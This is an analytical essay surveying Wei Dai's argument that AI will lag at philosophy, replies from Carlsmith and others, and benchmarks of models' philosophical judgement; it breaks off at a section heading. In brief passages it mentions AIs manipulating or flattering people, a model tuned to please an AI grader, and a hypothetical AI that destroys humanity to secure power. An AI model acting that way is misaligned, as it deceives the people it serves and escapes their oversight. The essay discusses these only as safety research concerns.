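# Efforts in the AI safety community to automate wisdom and philosophy

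## Wei Dai's argument that AI will be weak at philosophy

Some people in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) want AI systems that reason well about philosophy and give wise advice. They think people can build such systems, and must do so before AI shapes irreversible decisions, such as which values a civilisation run largely by machines will follow. Their confidence varies. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, thinks success is reasonably likely but not guaranteed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, counts the skill as part of a mature science of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has raised the issue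 since 2010, mostly on the forum LessWrong. He is also the most doubtful that AI will acquire the skill in time.

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning succeed. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions that have no agreed method of answering them, such as whether insects matter morally or how to assign probabilities when there may be many copies of oneself. A distributional shift is a change that puts a system in situations unlike those it was trained on, as when a self-driving car trained in California drives in snow for the first time.

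Dai argues that AI will get good at mathematics, programming and science well before it gets good at philosophy, and that this gap is dangerous. He has made the argument in forum posts and comments over sixteen years. He has run no experiments to test it, so most of the claims below depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

### Two ways to build a safe AI, both hard

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai started from a choice facing anyone who wanted to build "Friendly AI", then the term for a powerful AI that reliably acts for humanity's good. They could solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy themselves, or they could work out what philosophy is and how people do it, and program a machine to do the same. They had decades to do either. Dai was not optimistic about either route, but thought the second was slightly easier, or at least less tried.

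The second route assumes there is a working procedure to copy. Dai's evidence for one is the history of probability and decision theory, where people went from having no concept of probability to studying gambles, then to subjective probability and expected utility theory, and lately to doubts about parts of that theory. He found this progress surprising, since there was no selection pressure for philosophical ability among foragers and farmers. He suggested that nearly every possible mind may have this ability, that evolution may have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else, or that humans may just have been lucky, but he did not know how to tell which.

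Wei Dai described a mind that could be intelligent without being able to do philosophy. This agent begins with a fixed set of probabilities over every world a computer program could generate (the "universal prior"), revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent could be formidable. But Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the real world is of a kind that the prior left out, the agent can never find that out, whereas a human can recognize that the prior was wrong.

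Readers of the post questioned its claim of progress. One observed that once somebody answers a philosophical question, it becomes mathematics or science. Another agreed and said this explains philosophy's reputation for making no progress. Asked how many productive fields had split off from philosophy in the last 30, 100 or 150 years, commenters suggested psychology, mathematical logic, and the logics of possibility and time that Saul Kripke made rigorous around 1960. The list is respectable but leans heavily towards the mathematical end of philosophy, as does Dai's own example. Ethics, where the stakes for AI are highest, has no comparably clear example of progress, and Dai conceded in the same post that objective truth in ethics either does not exist or is much harder to find.

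### What kind of activity philosophy is

Nine years later, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai tried to say what the procedure might be. He offered several overlapping pictures.

In one argument, Dai treats philosophy as the human way of coping with distributional shift. Machine learning systems, he wrote, extrapolate more or less at random when an input is unlike their training data. People sometimes notice that a question is strange, feel confused, and stop to reason instead of applying an old habit. For example, a thoughtful person asked whether moral concern should extend to insects, or to a reinforcement learning algorithm, does not simply read the answer off past cases. A commenter replied that the feeling of confusion is not very mysterious, since a statistical agent that has seen a coin land heads a thousand times and then sees tails should become less sure of itself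 and start exploring. This explains how people notice a strange question but not how they then reason about it, which is the part Dai cares about. His description of machine learning is also dated, since models now cope with many unfamiliar problems in mathematics and code. In later comments he argues instead that training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and that philosophy supplies neither.

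Dai also describes philosophy as a general problem-solving method that is very slow. It may be able to tackle any question, but some questions have occupied people for thousands of years. It makes sense to use a slow general method to find faster specialized ones, and Dai thinks philosophers have done this. They worked out how to do science rather than settling scientific questions one by one, and they developed logic for mathematics and decision theory for decisions. Metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy itself.

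The slowness also explains why philosophical debate never seems to end. A proof settles a dispute in mathematics, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing gaps, but there may be no fixed number of rounds that is always enough in philosophy. This matters for scalable oversight, a family of safety methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one of these methods, debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Dai worries that no set length of debate would be enough for philosophical questions.

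His most exact comparison is with the General Turing Machine, a device from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and halts, so you know the answer is final. A General Turing Machine can edit what it has printed. It counts as solving a problem if it makes a finite number of edits and the last version is correct, even if it never halts.

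The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running, is an example. No ordinary Turing machine can solve it for every program, but a General Turing Machine can. It prints "no", starts running the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. It makes at most one edit and always ends up with the right answer. But as long as the output is "no", you can't tell whether it will change.

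Philosophy looks to Dai like the computation of a General Turing Machine, because people keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive and never get a signal that their current view is final. The comparison assumes that philosophy converges on correct answers. A General Turing Machine that solves a problem does so by definition, but nobody has shown that human philosophy converges on anything.

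Dai says that if such a machine were your only way to solve problems you badly needed to solve, you would try to find out how it worked and make copies. If you couldn't, you would surround it with layers of protection. For philosophy this means stopping technological progress by global agreement, or having AIs take their goals from simulated humans who keep thinking in a safe virtual world. The remaining option is to train a model to imitate the machine from its visible behaviour, but Dai argues that the machine may have internal state you cannot observe, and that without knowing how it works you cannot check that the imitation will reach the same answers.

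One commenter, who was more hopeful, suggested building increasingly good models of human philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning held back from training. If they kept agreeing, we could trust the actions that most of the models found acceptable. Dai thought this much riskier than protecting human philosophical reasoning itself. Every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and nobody would test for these because nobody yet knows they exist. He uses "solving metaphilosophy" to mean understanding how we do philosophy at least as well as we now understand how we do mathematics or science.

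### Proposing, evaluating, and changing one's mind

To show where imitation goes wrong, the 2019 post splits philosophical reasoning into parts:

- A: propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, drawn from some implicit distribution.
- B: evaluate the ideas and arguments already on the table.
- C: in the light of past arguments, update a hidden state that changes how one does A and B.

B looks easiest to learn. Developers could collect people's judgements of arguments, train a model to predict them, and then use an ordinary search algorithm to find the arguments that the model scores highest. Dai gives this some chance of working, but he does not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out A and C is harmless, especially in the long run. He thinks both will be hard to capture with machine learning, because there are few good examples of A to train on and nobody can observe the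 state in C.

Suppose somebody had built such a system in 1962 to find out what knowledge is. Many philosophers of the time accepted that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that you know something if you believe it, have good reason to, and it is true. A model trained on their ratings would have learned to rate arguments for that view highly, and a search through millions of candidates would have produced a superb defence of it. The next year Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper of counterexamples. In a simple case of the same kind, a man glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most people would deny that he knows the time. Without A, the search would have had no reason to produce this case, because it was looking for arguments the model already rated highly. Without C, the model would have scored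 the case by the standards of 1962 if somebody had typed it in, whereas philosophers who read Gettier changed what they demanded of any account of knowledge.

Searching for the highest-scoring argument can also select a bad one that the model overrates, even if such arguments are rare. Suppose the true quality *q* of candidate arguments is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's score is *q* plus an independent error with the same distribution. Score and quality then correlate at about 0.7. The top scorer among a million candidates gets roughly 6.9, about half of it from quality and half from luck, so the builders still end up with a very good argument. But suppose one candidate in 100,000 is a bad argument (*q* = −2) of a type that the model overrates by 12 points, so that it scores about 10. It might be a chain of 400 independent steps, each 99% likely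 to be right, which together have less than a 2% chance of all being right. A million candidates will contain about ten such arguments, and one of them will almost certainly get the top score. A trial on a thousand random arguments would miss the whole type 99 times out of 100. Dai mentions precautions against this problem, but they work only if someone can recognise a bad argument that scores well.

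Large language models now have A and C at least partly, since they can produce arguments and objections in any quantity, and what they have just read changes how they treat the next thing. Dai's scheme contains no test for whether they come up with the objections that matter. There is a little evidence on B. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models on how well they judge philosophical arguments, and newer models mostly beat older ones from the same company, as larger ones beat smaller ones. The result could have gone the other way, since training a model to please users might spoil its judgement, and safety training might make it slow to question accepted ideas. Still, ranking models against one another cannot show whether philosophy lags behind mathematics, and a model that reproduced today's ratings perfectly could be in the same position as the 1962 system.

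### The comparison with hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), Dai gave an everyday example of uneven ability. Image generators of the time painted impressive landscapes but drew hands with four fingers, six fingers or two thumbs. He considered the proposed explanations and asked which of them also applied to philosophy.

| Factor | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
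| Good training examples | Scarce: most hands in pictures are small, blurred or half hidden | Scarce |
| Unhelpful examples | Many | Many texts carry the label "philosophy" and do not help |
| Share of the training data | Low | Low |
| Making more good examples | Easy: take more photographs | Neither quick nor easy |
| Explicit understanding | Good: anatomy holds no deep mysteries | Poor |
| Judging the result | Anyone can spot a bad hand at once | Hard |

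The factors in the first three rows made hands difficult for AI to generate for a while. Dai expected that difficulty to pass because of the advantages in the last three rows, none of which philosophy has.

Some commenters doubted the example, suggesting that the landscapes might be just as wrong as the hands and that people notice errors in hands more easily. Dai answered that no human artist able to paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong. The commenters' suggestion is more troubling for philosophy, where most readers are poor at spotting errors and could miss ones as gross as a sixth finger. Another commenter distinguished two possibilities that the table combines. Good philosophical examples might exist but be laborious to collect, or people might be so unable to tell good from bad that there is nothing to collect. Dai said he gives some weight to each. The distinction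 matters because money and expert labour would fix only the first problem.

In a later comment, Dai reported that AI had become much better at drawing hands, though the leading models of early 2025 still could not count fingers. Shown an image with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. Their makers have since replaced all four models. Dai was right that hands would not stay hard for AI, and this fits his explanation, since hands are easy to photograph and judge. The improvement does not test the other half of his comparison, which concerns philosophy.

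### Why the problem stays neglected

Dai ended the hands post by complaining that more people were visibly working on hands than on philosophical reasoning. A few months earlier, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he had asked why virtually nobody else was interested. He described four acquaintances in AI safety. The first expected an early, well-aligned AI to make it possible to run human minds on computers, and would leave philosophy to those minds. The second was sure that philosophical competence would be easy, and had an unpublished idea for it that they were too busy to write up. The third kept metaphilosophy at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it was important but was better suited to other work. To Dai, humanity did not seem to have the problem under control.

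The complaint is less true than it was. Carlsmith now writes about the subject at length, and Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a tool meant to supply philosophical judgement fast enough for consequential decisions. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype, which so far covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

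In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai proposed an explanation for the neglect. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well release the AI without solving it. Dai argued that solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems could do net harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

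The argument's weak point is its premise that leaders will wait for legible problems to be solved. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If legible problems don't delay anybody, solving them doesn't shorten the time left to work on obscure ones. Dai also records a different reply, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that sometimes one has to solve the legible problem first to learn how to approach the obscure one.

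Five days later, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Dai listed the problems he had spent years trying to explain. They include AI philosophical competence, which he judged still largely illegible. He somewhat despaired of getting the whole list across to the people who matter, and wondered whether future AI advisors might understand what humans had not. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisors would need the philosophical competence he doubts they will have.

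### What he fears and what he would do

When a reader of the hands post asked what would go wrong, Dai gave three answers. The first was that efforts to have AI systems align their successors will fail; he holds elsewhere that AI-assisted safety research needs philosophical competence. The second was that technology will continue to advance faster than wisdom, and that if it becomes possible to fix values permanently, many people may lock in those of their religion or ideology to show loyalty to it. The third was that developers will end up with AIs optimised for persuasion, and people will have no defence against bad arguments that are presented well. The reader also asked why philosophy deserves more worry than economic policies that look good but aren't, and Dai replied that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy.

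Dai has since added that AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms, by flattering people's bad ideas or supplying plausible new ones faster than anybody can refute them. He has also said, against his own thesis, that AI might speed up philosophy more than science and technology, because philosophy does not have to wait for experiments. He was unsure what followed from this. It makes the lag look more like a result of how companies train their models than a feature of philosophy itself.

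Dai would prefer to pause AI development now. Others would pause later, when AI is capable enough to help with the hard questions. Dai replies that by then the AIs may be much better at everything else than at philosophy, and that an early pause would set a precedent for a second one. He would use the pause to work on metaphilosophy and to persuade companies to think about AIs that are uncertain about morality and aim to get it right. He now suspects that, without a pause, good strategic advice from AI may matter even more than good philosophy, since humans are terrible at strategy too.

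By July 2026, Dai had broadened his argument to include humans. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argues that people are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI. They are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, they are easy to manipulate, and their morality is partly a contest for status. Correcting these flaws will take a long time and may not succeed. Dai has some hope because people seem, mysteriously, to have improved over the centuries, and he wants to protect the conditions that let them. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* had proposed a "Long Reflection" before humanity takes any irreversible step, replied that the two ideas belong together. He also said he was not sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. This is a fair difficulty, because calling someone bad at a task implies a standard, and Dai argues that nobody has one for philosophy.

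In an interview that Forethought published in June 2026, Fin Moorhouse and Dai discussed whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. In his forum comments, Dai leans towards thinking that agreement is needed. His reason is that letting the better arguments win only works if people can tell which arguments are better, and they disagree about that too. He thinks resolving this would take an account of good deliberation so convincing that everyone accepted it.

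### Whether there is anything to solve

The sharpest criticism of the project came in a comment on the 2023 post, from someone who shared Dai's interests but had chosen to build a company instead. The commenter argued that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to metaphilosophy, and that a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. The commenter also thought humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Just as physicists build particle accelerators to understand the fundamentals, the commenter wrote, people who want to understand the human condition should try something comparably hard, such as founding an institution, and learn from failing at it. The commenter also doubted that a correct metaphilosophy exists, suggesting that people may just make things up from their starting assumptions and surroundings, and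 that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences.

Dai asked which philosophical questions this method would clear up, and who had ever used it successfully. The commenter replied that the burden of proof was on Dai, since people normally learn through contact with reality, and said that running a company had clarified a good deal, from practical decisions to personal values. The commenter did not name a philosophical question that anyone had settled this way. Dai's favourite example still gives the objection some support. Probability theory began with gambling, where a player with a wrong theory loses money. The later steps, such as the universal prior, owe much less to that kind of feedback, and these are the steps Dai now thinks are wrong or incomplete.

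Dai partly conceded the second doubt, that there is no correct metaphilosophy. He called this "definitely a possibility", said he had entertained it himself, and wished more people would study it. But he disagreed that metaphilosophy could wait until the danger of extinction had passed. Speaking selfishly, he wrote, he was a bit more scared of a future under an AI aligned only in some narrow technical sense than of death. He added that metaphilosophy seemed the least likely to do harm of all the AI-related topics he could work on.

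Another participant then reversed the objection, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI might find the right answers to philosophical questions for us, if such answers exist. If there are none, the participant argued, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand decisions to agents smarter than themselves. The reply was that this was "not an unreasonable position" and that the obstacle was time.

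## Arguments that philosophical skill will come by default or by training

Dai's argument depends on philosophy being unlike the subjects AI is already good at. Timothy Williamson, formerly the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophers exaggerate this difference. An April 2026 LessWrong post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, describes what his view would imply for AI.

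### Philosophy as one more science

Williamson counts philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics and computer science. He accepts that it has its own methods, but holds that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He suggests that theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. In his view, a philosopher who studies knowledge is interested mainly in knowledge itself, not in the word, just as an ornithologist is interested in birds. He also thinks philosophy advances more through small contributions from thousands of people, some great and some mediocre, than through visionary leaps.

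If the methods of philosophy and science overlap this much, an AI that can use those of science should be able to use those of philosophy too. If philosophical progress is incremental, many copies of the AI can work on different subproblems at once. If AI automated every other science but failed at philosophy, that would show that philosophy is exceptional.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the sciences vary a lot in how easily AI can take them over. Models now solve hard open problems in mathematics, while an AI that does biology still has to wait for cells to grow. Even if philosophy is as ordinary as Williamson says, it could still be the last field AI takes over, and Dai is worried about the order. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, though without much confidence, and wrote the post to make the opposing view better known.

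Dai replied in the comments that science and mathematics have partial formalisations. Science has Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction built on the universal prior, and mathematics has logic and set theory. Both are far from perfect, but he sees nothing even remotely like them for philosophy. He thinks this is because people understand the nature of mathematics and science much better than the nature of philosophy, which helps them formalise those fields, make progress in them and train AI to do them. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, our understanding of it lags so far behind.

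Dai's reply works better for mathematics than for science. Proof-checking software rests on formal logic and lets an AI check a proof instantly. But nobody teaches a model chemistry with Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly. Feedback from experiments is what helps there, so philosophy may be held back more by a lack of feedback than by a lack of formalisation. One commenter came close to this view, saying that philosophy differs from other fields in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, since contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and the world provides no corrective feedback. Another pointed out that geometers can define points and lines and move on, whereas philosophers have to keep studying the act of defining.

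### What evolution never selected for

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that most philosophical questions are unverifiable, meaning that nobody can check the answers by proof, experiment or later events. But humans seem to know the answers to some unverifiable questions. We know that stars that have receded beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we also know some less obvious things, such as that the best world is not simply the one with the highest average happiness.

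Humans gained philosophical ability as a by-product of evolution, which selected for reproduction and so favoured general intelligence and a stock of intuitions. The same might happen with AI, so that a superintelligent system would be good at philosophy by default. Developers can also train AI for philosophical skill directly, whereas evolution never selected for it in humans.

Dai made the same observation in 2010 but was less reassured by it, since humans might just have been lucky. If so, the analogy with evolution gives no reason to expect the same of AI. Bentham's Bulldog partly answers this by arguing that AIs learn from human writing and will probably pick up many human intuitions from it. Current models' answers already reflect the intuition that pointless, intense pain is bad. Learning from human writing could give AIs whatever good intuitions humans got by luck, but also human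 mistakes.

Another objection is that people may know moral truths only because those truths are facts about human attitudes, such as what we would value after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God. And if moral truths do depend on our attitudes, AI should find them easier to discover, because we can check what people would value on reflection.

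Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that AIs that fell short would probably still get closer than humans. The estimate has no date, so it does not contradict Dai, who worries about timing.

Bentham's Bulldog also admits that reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, and this possibility matters more than the 60%. A mind that starts out certain that animal pain doesn't matter can fit its other beliefs around that one without contradicting itself, and more intelligence would help it do so. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it could go either way, and suggests ways to train for philosophical skill in case it doesn't come by default. One is to have each generation of AIs grade the next, though such training can only reward what the grader can recognise.

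### Whether AIs would use the skill

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects AIs to become skilled at philosophy eventually and worries more about whether they will use that skill. His January 2026 essay focuses on how philosophers apply a concept to cases that nobody had in mind when they learned it. People have firm intuitions about familiar cases, which are like a model's training data. A philosopher proposes a principle that fits those intuitions, tests it on a strange case, and then revises the principle or gives up an intuition. The hope is to reach reflective equilibrium, where principles and judgements about cases fit together. One commenter, who has written a critique of reflective equilibrium, warned against building it into the definition of the philosophy that AIs are supposed to do.

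Like Dai, Carlsmith connects philosophy with distributional shift. AIs will have to apply concepts such as honesty and harm to decisions unlike any that humans have faced, sometimes without help.

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good at the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does that sort of philosophy. He thinks capability probably comes by default, since a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at this too. It would know how we would extend our ethics to a new dilemma, but it might not care. Disposition is therefore a problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has.

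The argument from definition doesn't cover earlier systems, which may be better than humans at everything except philosophy. Carlsmith grants that timing could matter, because people will want help with philosophy from these systems and may have to train them specially for it. On this point he is closer to Dai than his emphasis on disposition suggests.

Carlsmith calls his target "human-like" philosophy because he is not sure that a correct way of doing philosophy exists, especially in ethics. Take the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We might extend our present moral practices to this question in several ways, none of them objectively right. People may still care a great deal that an AI extends them in our way, even though we may not be able to say what our way is. If so, teaching an AI philosophy would resemble raising it in a culture more than teaching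 it mathematics. Humans would also disagree with one another about how to do philosophy. Carlsmith compares this problem to the question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and leaves both open.

His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly wrong, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. An advanced AI may be able to predict and steer people's reactions far better than a parent can steer a child's, so it will face such cases constantly. Often it could not just ask the person, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. The AI may also know that the person will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so choosing the wording raises the same problem.

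### How much philosophy alignment needs

Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety overestimate how much philosophy it requires. He wants AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, not an AI that people would trust to rule the universe based on its own reflections. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is out of bounds. An AI's concepts only have to withstand the pressure the AI will actually put on them. For example, an AI that keeps its behaviour within the bounds of honesty will meet fewer bizarre edge cases than one trying to be as honest as possible.

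Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable. People probably get questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, without disaster. A mistake threatens the whole future only if it sends civilisation permanently down the wrong path, as a bad early decision about how to govern space settlement might. Carlsmith therefore sees no need to answer the great questions now, or even to know what procedure would answer them. He would first build AIs that are safe in the obvious ways and then use them to work on the subtler problems. He admits that manipulation does not fit this plan well, since the AIs doing this work could already manipulate the people they help.

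He also argues that philosophy may be unusually hard to elicit because ethics never provides the kind of feedback that forecasting does. A forecast about AI in 2030 is hard to grade today, but one can learn something about the method by grading older forecasts or shorter-term ones. Philosophers may reach a consensus on an ethical question, but that does not show that the consensus is right.

Carlsmith's research programme starts with collecting excellent examples of human philosophy. He would especially like examples from practice, where somebody has to apply a principle to a new case on the spot, and fewer theoretical arguments of the kind found in journals. Law supplies such examples, because a judge's view of what law is affects how the judge reads a statute. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests separately whether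 models understand legal philosophies and whether they can apply them. Carlsmith would also train related skills, such as logic, forecasting and sensitivity to language.

People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so he would next have the best human judges grade the AIs' philosophy, then use scalable oversight to go beyond them. He also proposes experiments in which researchers let a model work towards reflective equilibrium about its own values, perhaps letting it modify itself inside a secure environment, and see where it ends up. Tools for inspecting a model's internal reasoning would help people judge both its conclusions and how it reached them. He expects AIs to help with all of this.

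### Dai's reply

Dai welcomed the attention and raised five objections. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive and has no ultimate source of truth behind it, and he doubts that existing or foreseeable tools can fix this. Human judgements also become unsafe to rely on when a superhuman system optimises against them. Scalable oversight is meant to help with that, but its public results have been underwhelming so far, and it faces special difficulties in philosophy. Based on his three-part model of philosophical reasoning, Dai also worries that even an AI that looks philosophically competent may have missed important parts of what humans do.

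Dai's remaining objection is to the term "human-like". He argues that people disagree so much about philosophy, even within one tradition, that many of their beliefs and ways of reasoning must be wrong. An AI's makers would have to either impose their own tradition on the rest of humanity without its consent, or reproduce the whole range of human traditions or a compromise between them. Dai finds neither option acceptable. Carlsmith had noted the disagreement and set it aside, but that is harder to do when training an AI, because someone has to choose the examples.

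Much of the disagreement is about whether people could still correct course after building AIs that are strong in most areas but weak in philosophy. Carlsmith's plan assumes that they could, with those AIs' help. Dai thinks it would then be too late to pause. He later noticed a narrow way out, in which the AIs realise that they are bad at philosophy, see what that implies for strategy, and support a pause themselves. He expects AIs to lack this strategic competence by default too, but thinks that may be somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence.

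### Tests of philosophical judgement

The most direct measurement of current models comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The index combines three tests:

- Judging arguments (60% of the score). The model rates 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, and the researchers compare its ratings with those of experts.
- Consistency (20%). If a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, for example, it has contradicted itself.
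- Decision theory (20%). The model answers 407 multiple-choice questions, about situations where somebody can predict its behaviour or where it deals with near copies of itself.

Guessing would score zero. Because experts disagree, even ideal ratings would get only about 85 on the first test, which makes the best possible total about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the leader was Claude Opus 5 with 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the decision theory questions right. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling on judging arguments in about a year.

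This is the best evidence the optimists have, and it deserves some weight. But Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments herself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the result as a correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', so a model with better judgement than the experts would score lower for disagreeing with them. The consistency test rewards coherence, which Bentham's Bulldog fears may be all that reasoning produces.

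An example in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, an earlier and smaller collection from the same team, shows how a capable model can misjudge a philosophical objection. The example starts with an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because that premise is only about what somebody believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

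The same researchers compared models with and without extended "thinking" before they answer. They measured error as the share of pairs of critiques that a model puts in the wrong order, weighted by the size of the mistake; random answers score 0.173. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, but differences of this size are mostly noise. The researchers guessed that developers train models to think mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over. If so, that would count against the argument from Williamson. But their ranking offers some evidence the other way. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length, had an error of 0.094, while GPT-4.1, which lacks that training and whose version is dated two days earlier, had 0.127. The two models may differ in other respects, though.

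*ArgBench* (2026) covers 46 tasks involving arguments, such as finding them in a text or writing new ones. Judging an argument's quality was the hardest skill across five families of models. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were clearest on skills other than judging quality.

### Research proposals as a stand-in

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related ability, judging research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Claude Fable 5 picked the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of these pairs. The estimate for humans is 77%, or 83% on the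 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

With 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would reach 60% about one time in 26, and Baig and colleagues tested so many models that some could score that high by luck. Almost all the models' scores were not clearly different from chance, including that of Claude Opus 5, the leader on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. So a model can be good at rating philosophical arguments and still fail to identify the research that experts would back, which suggests that answering unverifiable questions takes more than one skill. But each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about which models are better.

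Some of the gap may come from the set-up. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. Neither the researchers nor the model had much chance to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

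Judging safety proposals is only a proxy for philosophy. The proposals describe experiments, so someone could run both experiments in a pair and see which taught more, but there is no such check for a theory of consciousness. A model might also choose badly because it doesn't know which experiments are practical, and that mistake would be weak evidence about its ethics. Baig and colleagues kept only cases where their experts were confident and had a clear preference, whereas confident experts disagree on many philosophical questions.

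Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits Dai's expectation that AI does best where feedback is easy to get, since a flaw in a study's design is easier to point to than a dull question. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses that put AI's taste in experiments above a human expert baseline, so any lag probably depends on the kind of judgement involved.

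The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees a similar split in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression of one model, but it fits poorly with the idea that wisdom comes with intelligence.

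Almost all of these tests measure how well models judge other people's ideas, but philosophy also requires coming up with new ones. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing this, in which one model writes a new argument against a position and another grades it after seeing how experts rated earlier arguments against the same position. They hope to add the results to their index. A harder test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1963, ask it what is wrong with defining knowledge as justified true belief, and see whether it finds Gettier's counterexamples.

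## The 2024 essay competition and its dispute over what wisdom is

Dai complained in 2023 that almost nobody else was interested in metaphilosophy. In April 2024, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on metaphilosophy and the related subject of wisdom. Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) set a deadline of 14 July.

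Cotton-Barratt argued that AI will take over more kinds of thinking and will put people in situations where they have a lot to lose and little experience to go on. Whether they choose well will depend at first on human thought, and later on whether AI can think well about new situations. He worried that the ability to automate clever actions would develop faster than the ability to automate wise ones. When asked whether this was just a way of making AI more capable, he answered "Maybe!", but argued that a system's wisdom could keep up with its general intelligence or fall behind it.

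Cotton-Barratt hoped to prevent practical and philosophical mistakes by both people and AIs. One of his examples was an AI that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, wishes it hadn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the competition announcement replied that a wiser system with bad goals would be more dangerous. Cotton-Barratt accepted that wisdom might not straightforwardly increase safety. His example applies only to an AI that would, on reflection, have wanted to spare humans. Wisdom would only help any other AI avoid the blunders that might have given people a chance to stop it.

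### How the competition worked

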